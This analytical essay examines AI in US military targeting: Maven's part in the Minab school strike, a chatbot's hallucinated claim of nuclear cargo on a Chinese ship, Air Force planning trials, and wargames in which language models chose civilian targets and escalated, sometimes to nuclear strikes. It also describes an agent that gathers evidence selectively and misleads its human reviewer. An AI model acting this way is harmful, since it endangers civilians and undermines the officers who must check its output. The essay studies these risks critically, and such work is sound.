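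The research group Airwars spent months identifying the victims from public information. It established the names of 157 of the dead, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Of these, 123 were children aged 13 or younger and 34 were adults, most of them school staff. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers. The Airwars figure is best read as a minimum because it covers only people the group could identify.

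The school building once belonged to an adjacent base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 a fence divided the school from the base and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Torpey reports that the work appears to have been finished by 2017, and that a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

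American databases still listed the site as military. According to The New York Times (2026), a preliminary inquiry found in March that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates for the strike from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. People briefed on the inquiry said it had not yet explained why nobody double-checked the data.

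### The analyst's note

At least one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, The Decoder reports, but the tool had no link to the official target database. Reviewers looked at the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

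The age of the photographs doesn't fully explain the mistake. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The playground markings were visible from space by 2018. If both dates are right, a reviewer who considered that the site might be a school could perhaps have recognised one in the old picture, provided it was sharp enough. Semafor's sources thought that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. That defence is weaker if the picture came from 2019 rather than 2013, because the markings were visible by then.

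The note matters for language models because an assistant can search only the databases its builders have connected. An assistant that drew on MIDB alone would have described the school as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility and cited a genuine record, with a working link. One that was also connected to the analyst's tool might have found the note and put it in the first line, which is the best argument for giving such software wider access. A map symbol drawn from the MIDB entry would also have marked the school as military, so the faulty record is not a reason to prefer either format.

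### Warnings that officials bypassed

In July CNN reported that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. According to The New Arab, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", and that this had directly contributed to the strike. Analysts had been unable to update all of the information before the attack began, and one source said it "was obviously old info".

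This makes the strike look less like a technical failure. The software could have given a useful warning without understanding the photograph, just by comparing the date of the last verification with the current date. But such warnings are easy to dismiss, because most old records are still correct. If 600 of 1,000 entries are old and six of those 600 are wrong, then 594 of the 600 alerts will concern targets that the records describe correctly. Staff who have clicked through hundreds of these alerts without consequence will probably click through the next one, especially when an attack is about to begin. A sentence such as "commercial imagery from 2018 shows a playground" would be much harder to dismiss than a reminder about a date, but a person or a program would first have to find the playground in the imagery.

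In Torpey's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, officials said that striking more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours had left less time for additional confirmation. At ten minutes per target, one person would need about 21 eight-hour days to check 1,000 targets. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90% over several years, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

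Vetting, an optional check by intelligence agencies, might have caught the error. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. It is unclear whether Central Command asked for it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting was a dying career field and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

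### What staff expected of Maven

Bloomberg's investigation, published on 18 September, gave the most direct evidence of how people relied on the software. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence on a target. Staff had entered the Minab site along with other candidates, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day. The time needed for work on target lists had fallen from hours to minutes.

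Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. That may well be right under the contracts, but the people using the software may not have known it. If a system ranks a target highly, a user could reasonably assume that the ranking took account of the age of the record. Officials under investigation may also prefer to share the blame with a supplier, and Palantir has an interest in avoiding it.

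CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts are hard to reconcile. If the platform displayed alerts about old intelligence, users had some reason to expect Maven to flag stale records. Perhaps the alerts belonged to a different program from the one planners used to rank targets, and the planners assumed that any warning would carry over. Or perhaps senior officials dismissed the alerts, and staff further along saw a file with no warning and assumed it had no problems. In that case, the same event would look like recklessness to CNN's sources and like overreliance to Bloomberg's. The two reports also describe somewhat different checks, since a program that can detect that a record is old may not be able to detect that it contradicts a photograph.

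According to Torpey, it is unclear even from Bloomberg's account why anyone thought Maven would find contradictions. A program that summarises files in good English may seem to have understood them and noticed anything odd, though none of the reported testimony supports this explanation. A neat ranked list could create the same impression. No public source shows that text from a language model caused the error at Minab, or even that a reviewer read such text about the site. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that some users believed a targeting system performed a check that it did not perform.

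### Whether to blame people or software

Critics blamed AI within days of the strike. On 18 March, Semafor reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign held humans alone responsible. They said analysts would have added a fixed site like Minab to the target list well before the war, and human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Semafor added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school, which was even in Iranian business listings.

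Later reports support the first part of that case, confirming that the error began with a record people had failed to correct. The second part is weaker because it compares what the staff did with what an ideal program might have done. A model that answers only from a classified database will not find a business listing, however capable it is.

Semafor's conclusion also came six months before Bloomberg's sources described overreliance on Maven. In their account, the mistake depended on both the old record and the reviewers' trust in the software. Overreliance is a human error, but a different software design might have changed what the reviewers checked, so blaming people alone would overlook the design's possible role.

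### Changes to Maven and the unreleased inquiry

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

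Palantir has built something close to the check that staff wrongly believed they already had. Whether it makes strikes safer depends on how many errors it catches and how reviewers respond. Suppose that ten files in 1,000 are wrong and that reviewers on their own find five of them. If the new check finds eight, only two errors get through even if the reviewers stop looking. If it finds three and the reviewers stop looking, seven get through, compared with five before. The check has reportedly caught "some" anomalies, but nobody has said how many it missed, so it is unclear which case applies.

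The Pentagon has been slow to explain any of this. Its investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, another account of CNN's reporting. That month, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth to ask what part Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the site. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation.

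As of 22 September, the Pentagon had not released the report or formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, had testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. A United Nations fact-finding mission had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed a war crime. Most of what outsiders know about Maven's part in the strike still comes from anonymous officials who spoke to the press.

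### The Chinese ship

During the same war, American forces came close to boarding a Chinese vessel in the Middle East because of a flawed intelligence report prepared with the help of AI, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The intelligence report indicated that the ship was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. CNN, which broke the story on 18 September, relied on four anonymous sources.

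The retellings differ on who or what made the mistake. The Straits Times attributes the misidentification to an analyst, while Torpey attributes it to a chatbot that hallucinated the cargo when a special operations analyst used it. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes a false report produced with AI's help, which is compatible with both. Most likely the model produced the claim and the analyst accepted it. If the analyst had some record of the cargo to check the claim against, accepting it was overreliance.

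A track display could hardly have produced this error, because it has no field for describing what is in a ship's hold. The chatbot made the claim about nuclear components in a sentence, which then reached people who had not seen the chat. A single near miss doesn't show how often chatbots have helped analysts identify a cargo correctly. But of the incidents reported from the Iran war, this is the one in which a model's own statement is said to have moved forces towards an operation. Unlike at Minab, the Americans stopped the mistake in time, and the boarding did not go ahead.

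## Planning trials and simulations of machine-written courses of action

In a planning trial, the organisers give people and machines the same problem and compare the results. The comparison can show how the same staff would have done without the software, which reports from the Iran war can't. The US Air Force has run such trials in Las Vegas since April 2025, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week sprint, software teams build small AI tools for one step of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and weapons during an operation, and military crews try them out.

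Some of these tools probably contain no language model. The Air Force discussed the risk of language models hallucinating in the third sprint, so at least some teams presumably used them. But a program that proposes thousands of weapon pairings an hour more likely runs a conventional search. The trials are therefore better evidence about machine-made plans in general than about the fluent prose that language models write.

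### The three sprints of 2025

The first sprint took place in April 2025, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* explains that the sprint's tools worked out which actions, such as attacking or resupplying, were possible, permissible and desirable towards an object on the battlefield. The Air Force claimed a sevenfold gain in speed with no more mistakes than people made. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then headed the team behind the series, told Breaking Defense that machine errors were "on par with human error, not bad for a week's worth of coding", apparently referring to this sprint.

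The second sprint, in the summer of 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that six companies and one military team first watched crews do the job unaided, then built tools to help them. In the final demonstrations, the organisers compared crews working alone with crews using the tools. The tools produced results in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and the department rated the software as accurate as people.

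Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave reporters a more cautious account that September. Crews had needed about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates a 400-fold difference in speed. But the general said the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and their faults were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example of a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud. The wording of such a plan would not look odd, so a reviewer would have to know how the sensor works and think to check the weather.

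So many options would be hard to review. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is an average of 300 per problem. One tool in the sprint gave valid recommendations 70% of the time, though the department said a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, about 90 of 300 options for one target would be invalid, and an officer who spent ten seconds on each option would need 50 minutes to read all 300. In practice the officer would read only the first few, so the software's ranking would matter more than the number of options.

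The third sprint, in September 2025, required complete courses of action. A plan for a bomber might need a route, refuelling, reconnaissance and a way to suppress air defences. Seven teams took part, with American, Canadian and British operators. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that the tools produced plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. Of the best tool's plans, 97% were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the plans people made. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the series, said that the team had seen no hallucinations.

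### Why the results differ

Claude's remark and the 97% figure became public about four months apart. Most of the apparent jump from unreliable to nearly perfect output probably has causes other than improvement in the tools that autumn.

The 97% figure is for the best tool, whereas Claude was describing the second sprint's tools in general. The Air Force has not published the share of workable plans for the other tools in the third sprint. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who used them, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation, which suggests that officers still had to fix them.

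The winning company had also prepared its data with unusual care. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026) that people and machines received the same 20 or so pages of guidance and weapons data, and that this company had "normalized all the data", adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the narrative passages into a form its software could use. A command at war can't count on data this well prepared, as the outdated record behind the Minab strike showed.

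Weather may also explain part of the improvement. In Claude's example from the second sprint, cloud cover was what made the plan bad. In the third sprint, the simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. SIGNAL Media quotes the laboratory's commander describing weather as a problem for the crew to discuss and work around. If the scorers didn't check a tool's plans against the weather, the tool could have had the same fault as before and still reached 97%.

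The human score of 48% needs equally careful interpretation. Ohlund said that the organisers had deliberately taken operators outside their normal training, given them one hour to solve problems spanning air, space, sea and cyber operations, and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to work with unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they knew. The material was new to the tools too, but Ohlund said that "the computer does not forget." The result is good evidence that software can help people who face an unfamiliar problem with too much to read, but much weaker evidence about its value to experienced planners doing their usual work.

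On this reading, the accounts are compatible. Some tools made subtle mistakes after two weeks of development, people also made many mistakes, and one well-prepared tool did far better than stressed crews on a different task. Ohlund himself said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

### Who judged the plans

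Henley does not say who judged whether plans were viable, or whether they knew which plans came from machines. That knowledge could have biased the scores in either direction. An officer who distrusts software might mark its plans down, and an organiser who hopes to continue the programme might score them generously. Removing the authors' names wouldn't be enough, because a machine's plan may be recognisable from its format. All the plans would also need the same layout before they were scored.

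The account also omits the number of plans behind each percentage. If crews wrote only 25 plans and 12 were workable, the observed rate would be 48%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 67%. The best tool would still be ahead, but the size of its lead would be less certain.

In May 2026 the Air Force ran an experiment called MASH, which joined three kinds of tool into one sequence. The software recommended actions against a target, ranked the means of carrying them out, and added the supporting forces. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley) reports that the operators who used the tools also served as "expert evaluators", with the developers sitting behind them. This is a sensible way to improve software quickly but a poor way to measure it, because the evaluators knew whose work they were judging.

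Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that the team could complete five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. The crew had also had a week of practice, which may explain some of the gain. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data were still being analyzed and did not say what share of the plans were workable (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Errors can accumulate when several tools are used in sequence. If each of three tools is independently right 90% of the time, and a mistake by any of them spoils the plan, about 73% of plans would be sound.

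The next sprint took place in July 2026, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. Veteran operators from the laboratory wrote the scenarios, which included changes to the rules of engagement during the exercise. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that compared crews' performance with and without the tools in real time. This is a better design than comparing one week with the next, but the account includes no figures for speed or for the quality of the plans.

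### COA-GPT

A game can apply the same scoring rules to every plan, whoever wrote it. Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich, two US Army researchers, used this approach in 2024 to test COA-GPT, an early planning tool built on a general-purpose language model. They gave the model relevant military doctrine and a description of the mission in text and images, and it drafted a course of action within seconds. A commander could then comment in ordinary language, and the model would revise the draft. The researchers played out the plans in a militarised version of the strategy game StarCraft II and compared the results with those of programs that had learned by playing.

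*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) classes COA-GPT as a test of speed, strategic alignment and responsiveness to a commander's input. COA-GPT is now mainly of historical interest because the models behind it are long out of date. Its treatment of feedback is still relevant, since a commander who corrects a draft has at least read it closely enough to object. But a higher score after a correction shows that the model can follow advice, not that a hurried officer would have spotted the fault.

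### How often models chose civilian targets

Drinkall used no human planners. In each simulated air war, one language model played six unnamed countries for 14 turns. Each country could choose three actions per turn from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to missile strikes, and a separate prompt summarised events before the next turn. Drinkall ran 30 games with each of three models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, and split them equally among settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

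Fifteen of the 30 actions were strikes, five each on military, civilian and "dual-use" targets, meaning those that serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall gave every civilian and dual-use target a fixed casualty value, the average of three historical attacks of that kind. A bridge counted as 5, a railway station as 30, a refugee camp as 86 and a hospital as 210. Four measures follow from this:

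- The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes on purely civilian targets per game. Such strikes conflict with the legal principle of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilians.
- The dual-use target rate is the same average for dual-use targets, which an attacker may sometimes lawfully strike.
- The mean casualty value is the average value of all the civilian and dual-use strikes a model chose.
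- The maximum casualty value takes the worst such strike in each game and averages it over the games.

| Model | Civilian strikes per game | Games with any civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per game | Mean casualty value, turns 1–4 | Turns 5–9 | Turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | about 67% | 17.43 | 24.9 | 22.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about 33% | 16.83 | 13.4 | 21.4 | 22.0 |
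| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | about 17% | 14.77 | 12.5 | 17.0 | 23.3 |

All three models sometimes attacked civilians, but far less often than chance would predict. Six countries each took three actions in each of 14 turns, making 252 choices per game. Picking at random from the list would have produced about 42 civilian strikes per game, and even LLaMA-3.1 averaged fewer than four. The models evidently avoided such targets, but not reliably enough to be trusted with the choice.

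The differences between models are less certain than they appear in the table. LLaMA-3.1 chose significantly more civilian strikes than Gemini-2.5, but GPT-4o did not differ significantly from either. The three models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes. LLaMA-3.1 also scored highest on maximum casualty value. Region had little effect on civilian strikes.

The rise in casualty values during the game may matter more to military users. Across all models, the mean rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Because each target's value is fixed, the models must have shifted towards targets where more civilians would die. Drinkall did not establish why. One possibility is that each new prompt contained a longer record of violence, and the models continued the pattern. Staff who refine a plan with an assistant over many exchanges could see a similar shift, and testers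 would miss it if they asked each question only once.

Drinkall acknowledges that offering strikes as half of the available actions may have encouraged aggression, and that without human players the study cannot show whether officers would have done better. The models were also acting as governments at war, not drafting options for a commander. The list of actions clearly labelled hospitals, so a reviewer could easily reject a proposal to bomb one, but strikes on dual-use targets were far more common in every model's games and take much more judgment to assess. The three models are old by now, but newer ones are not obviously more careful. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) found that commercial models usually complied when asked to find people and targets in aerial images, and often targeted civilians.

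### Escalation and the wording of the prompt

Drinkall adapted the game from Rivera and colleagues' 2024 study of escalation. In that study, five models played eight countries for 14 simulated days, and all five tended to escalate, occasionally as far as nuclear weapons. The model that escalated most was the only one whose developers had not trained it on human ratings of its answers.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) asked whether an ordinary user could reduce this tendency. They reran the version of the game that starts without a crisis, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Every action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear strike. With the original prompt, the average score per country was 6.37.

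One change was to lower the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, from 1.0 to 0.01. The average score fell by 48%, to 3.33, and varied less between games. The other change was to add fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Adding a summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8%. Telling the model to write down how it would balance its objectives against the risk of provoking an adversary lowered it by 28%, and telling it to write about de-escalation strategies lowered it by 57%, to 2.76. The de-escalation prompt led to no nuclear actions, compared with about six across ten games with the original prompt.

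Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result weakens the claim that escalation is a fixed trait of these systems. But it is unsurprising that a model escalates less when told to think about de-escalation, and prompts can also push a model the other way, as with the request in Palantir's 2023 video, which asked only for attacks. Elbaum and Panter also acknowledge that their score does not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a country that did nothing would have scored well. They tested a single model, with ten games for each change, and escalation still rose somewhat by the end of the game under every prompt and setting they tried. They did not measure the choice of targets, so it is unknown whether such prompts would also reduce the civilian strikes that Drinkall counted.

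### Whether officers caught the bad plans

In Las Vegas, a plan counted as workable if it fit the scenario's rules and the weapons data in the briefing. If that data overstates a jammer's chance of blinding a radar, people and machines can both write a plan that counts as workable but would fail in combat. A real enemy may also respond in ways that no scenario writer thought of. A score of 97% therefore does not mean a 97% chance of success in combat. Every wargame has these problems, and staffs still learn a good deal from wargames.

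The more serious gap in the published results of the DASH trials is that they don't show how many unworkable plans the crews approved. They show how fast the tools were and, in some cases, how many of their plans were workable. Claude said that a person would have to check the machine's plans "for the foreseeable future", and Ohlund told SIGNAL Media about a possible later arrangement in which the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations and a person "will then just make some final decisions". Both arrangements depend on people recognising bad plans.

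In the third sprint, 52% of the crews' own plans were unworkable. This gives some reason to worry, because some of the same people would presumably have struggled to find the flaw in a machine's plan for the same problem. Checking a plan may be easier than writing one, since an officer who would never have thought of a certain route can still see that it requires more fuel than is available. But an officer who doesn't know how a jammer works will have trouble both writing and checking a plan that uses one.

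The Air Force could measure this with the people and software it already has. Organisers could include ten plans with known faults, such as the infrared weapon under cloud, in a set of 100 and count how many of the ten the crews approve. They could then repeat the test with two tools, one that is right 97% of the time and one that is right 70%. Crews using the more accurate tool would see fewer bad plans, but they would have less practice at finding them and might approve a larger share of those they saw.

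## Programmes and trials of agents that task sensors and assemble targeting steps

In the Las Vegas trials, the organisers supplied the target and the briefing data, and the tools only had to produce plans. An agent can also search for the target, send a drone to photograph it and pass the result to other software before anyone reads its output. Its reviewer therefore has to judge how it gathered the evidence as well as what it wrote.

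### One request through an agent

In the earlier invented example of the launcher beside the Velin grain depot, an officer asks an agent to find any rocket launcher that threatens the river crossing and to propose a strike. The example combines functions that suppliers describe separately.

1. The agent splits the goal into steps. In doing so it settles what "threatens" means, perhaps any launcher within range today.
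2. It queries databases. It picks the sources, the search terms and the dates, and it decides when to stop looking.
3. It requests imagery. Three sites might hide a launcher and only one drone is free, so sending the drone to the depot leaves the other two unwatched.
4. It receives a detection, a launcher label with the score 0.82. If a builder set the threshold at 0.8 months ago, the vehicle now counts as a launcher.
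5. It sends the position and target type to a weapon-pairing program and selects two guided rockets from the results. The pairing program doesn't need the 0.82, so the doubt can drop out here.
6. It drafts the target package, which means choosing what goes in the summary, what goes in an annex and what to omit.
7. It presents the package for approval, at a time and beside alternatives that it has also selected.

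With an assistant, the officer would have made most of these requests one by one, as the operator does in Palantir's 2023 demonstration, and could have seen the score before anyone mentioned rockets. With the agent, the officer doesn't look at the work until step seven. Builders can require human approval at any earlier step, but each approval slows the agent, and speed is what makes agents attractive.

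Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), a white paper from a company that sells such systems, describes how steps three and four could work. A ground sensor detects a tremor and sends its location to a coordinating agent, which turns a camera or drone towards the spot. If several sensors trigger at once, the software gives more resolution to the event it ranks as most dangerous and drops or summarises data from less critical areas. Scale expects agents to take over the "first pass" at interpreting events, while humans "set intent, apply judgment, and own the risk".

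### Already in use

Maven already combines many of these steps. Klare reports that Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March that staff could identify a target, choose a course of action and act on it "all from one system". Maven also identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike. After an attack, it can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. More than 100,000 people use the system, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

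In Stanley's description, commanders still click to select a target and then a strike package. The clicks are a modest safeguard because they require a person to see an intermediate result. An agent could carry out the same sequence without the clicks.

Most agents built by military staff have no known connection to targeting. In March 2026 the Pentagon added Agent Designer to its GenAI.mil portal so that staff without coding experience could build agents. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* suggests using the agents for after-action reports, memos based on images, and financial analysis. Google supplies the tool for unclassified work (Kelly 2026, *Gemini for Government*).

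Staff built more than 100,000 agents in the first five weeks, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*. The Pentagon's digital and AI office put the total at hundreds of thousands by June (CDAO, 2026). Many are probably little more than saved instructions, but inspecting each of the first 100,000 for an hour would take one person about 50 working years. Slides from the Defense Standardization Program (2026) describe connecting such agents directly to live military datasets, which would make the effects of a badly built agent more serious.

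### On trial

Thunderforge is the best-documented American project that uses agents for war planning. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, gave Scale the prototype contract in March 2025, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) lists the functions the Pentagon wanted, including summarising information, drafting plans and orders, and automatically wargaming courses of action. The Indo-Pacific and European commands were to receive Thunderforge first, and other commands later if it met expectations.

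By January 2026 both commands were testing it, according to Scale. Planners ask for a computer simulation in ordinary language, and agents run it and report the results. Simulation normally requires specialists and can take days, so staffs often drop it first in a crisis, and being able to keep it would be a real gain. But agents can also change the variables and start further runs themselves. The best result from a thousand runs will usually overstate how good the plan is, because part of its score is luck, so a planner would need to see the other results too, or at least their spread.

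One trial result has appeared, in which planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work of equal or higher quality. It is reported in *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a Breaking Defense item that attributes the test to an unnamed "leading defense research organization" and then describes a new Scale eBook. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page on Defense One's site, presents the result as a 36% cut in total planning time, but mission analysis is only one stage of planning. If it takes a quarter of the total time, cutting that by 36% saves 9% overall.

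The modest figure is more believable than the 400-fold gain from the Air Force's second sprint, since it seems to measure how long people took to do a job with help. Using control groups is also better than comparing a crew with itself a week earlier. But outsiders can't judge how reliable the result is without knowing the number of teams or the grading method, and equal average quality doesn't show whether the teams caught the agents' mistakes. The Pentagon's enthusiasm doesn't depend on this one test, since in May it had already raised its agreement with Scale from $100 million to $500 million, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026).

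NATO is testing agents on its own version of Maven. In a wargame set in the far north in 2030, an agent recommended where to place an AWACS, a radar aircraft that watches the surrounding airspace. Forces News' *Nato wargame trains army of AI agents to counter Russian aggression* quotes the advice, which begins, "Keep it from the TU-95 bomber and closing on the Udaloy destroyer". This presumably means the aircraft should stay away from both, but a hurried reader could take it as an instruction to approach the destroyer, a mistake that an arrow on a map would prevent.

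Overnight, engineers at the wargame also built a workflow in which software generates new orders from an existing order, simulates them and drafts tasks for troops. Captain Justin Cobb, a naval officer, got a six-page warning order in 45 seconds and estimated that the formatting and language alone would have taken two days. Six pages still take as long to read, and the engineers had little time to test a workflow they built in one night.

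The Palantir workflow that Janes described in May 2026 comes closest to an actual strike. Once a human has approved the target, which in trials was done by phone or tablet, software connects the sensor to the weapon. Rozouvan also reports an example from a Palantir representative, in which the platform sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer over Link 16, a military data link. The pilot would only need to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. The representative presented this as part of an automated strike "that works". Janes understood that some European forces were further ahead than others in making such connections.

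Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence work, said that a human remains in the loop and that the military chooses how far to automate, within the law. The Link 16 example nominally has two human checks, the approval and the missile release. The release adds little as a check unless the pilot has independent information about the target. Link 16 mostly carries formatted data, so the pilot would probably see something like a track display, and only the person who approved the target would have any written rationale.

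### Agent Network

The Department of War (2026) listed Agent Network among seven priority projects in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of 9 January. The memo defined the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" and required a first demonstration within six months. The department announced the launch on 25 June, with the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners and Palantir and Lumbra, an AI defence company, as suppliers.

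According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds". The department also says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". That may be formally accurate because a commander makes the choice, but the commander chooses from options that software has already selected, for example three drawn from a scan of thousands of reports.

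The announcement promises rigorous testing but contains no test results. The January memo gives some reason to doubt that testing will determine how fast systems are deployed. It requires monthly reports on deployment speed and cycle time, and separate measures of usage and mission impact, but not error rates. One awkwardly worded sentence seems to include testing and certification among the policies that delay new systems. The memo also says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This could be right in a war against an equally fast enemy, but the memo doesn't estimate either risk.

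Suppliers must also be able to deliver new models within 30 days of public release. Newer models will often make fewer mistakes, but tests of an agent running on the old model are only partial evidence of how it will perform on the new one. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes an intelligence security official from outside the programme who was enthusiastic about agents, but who called tracking each one's performance a major challenge and thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

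### A case built by its advocate

An agent that both gathers the evidence and writes the recommendation can mislead a reviewer without writing anything false. Suppose the vehicle at the depot is a crane lorry, and each new photograph has an independent 10% chance of being wrongly labelled as showing a launcher. An agent that requests up to five photographs and stops at the first match will get a match 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). A reviewer who sees only the matching photograph may think the risk of a false match was just 10%. A list of the earlier photographs, none of which matched, would correct that impression.

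An agent that controls sensors affects what evidence exists, whereas a report missed by a search can still be found later. If the agent keeps a drone over one of three sites all morning, a reviewer may have no images of the other two. Scale expects commanders to focus on "AI-curated options" instead of reviewing raw data for every decision. Nobody could review all the data, but a reviewer needs some evidence that the agent did not choose.

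Human analysts also look where they already suspect something, and a tired one may not check again. An agent can request a second photograph as readily for the fortieth file of the day as for the first. The American process limits one analyst's influence by separating target development from vetting and validation. Designers could copy this by having a second agent, with its own access to the sensors, look for evidence against the target. But if both agents run on the same model, they may misread a photograph in the same way.

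### Ten steps at 98%

If ten steps are each right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten are right about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). Of 50 targeting packages, about nine would contain at least one error. For all ten steps to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

Errors are seldom independent in practice. If the same difficult cases caused errors at every step, the chain could be right as often as 98% of the time, whereas if no two errors fell in the same package, it would be right 80% of the time. The 82% figure, which assumes independent errors, is therefore close to the worst case for steps of this quality. Shared errors are harder to notice, though, because the agents' outputs can agree and still be wrong. A wrong coordinate copied into the drone request, the weapon match and the package will make all three agree, and so might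 false content that an adversary plants in a source all the agents use.

The calculation also counts a misspelt unit name and a wrong building as equal failures. It leaves out later steps that correct earlier errors, as when a close photograph shows that a supposed launcher is a crane.

A single figure for every step is also unrealistic because a model can complete a long task and fail a short one. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, cites results from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts. The same model twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An agent may therefore fail at a step that looks trivial to an officer, and Nichols argues for qualifying agents on a mission's actual tasks.

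Uneven reliability can make human checking more effective, provided somebody measures the reliability of each step. A chain of ten steps, nine of them 99.9% reliable and one 80% reliable, is right about 79% of the time. A person who checks only the weak step, and checks it perfectly, raises that to 99%. If all ten steps were 98% reliable, checking one of them perfectly would raise the figure only from 82% to 83%.

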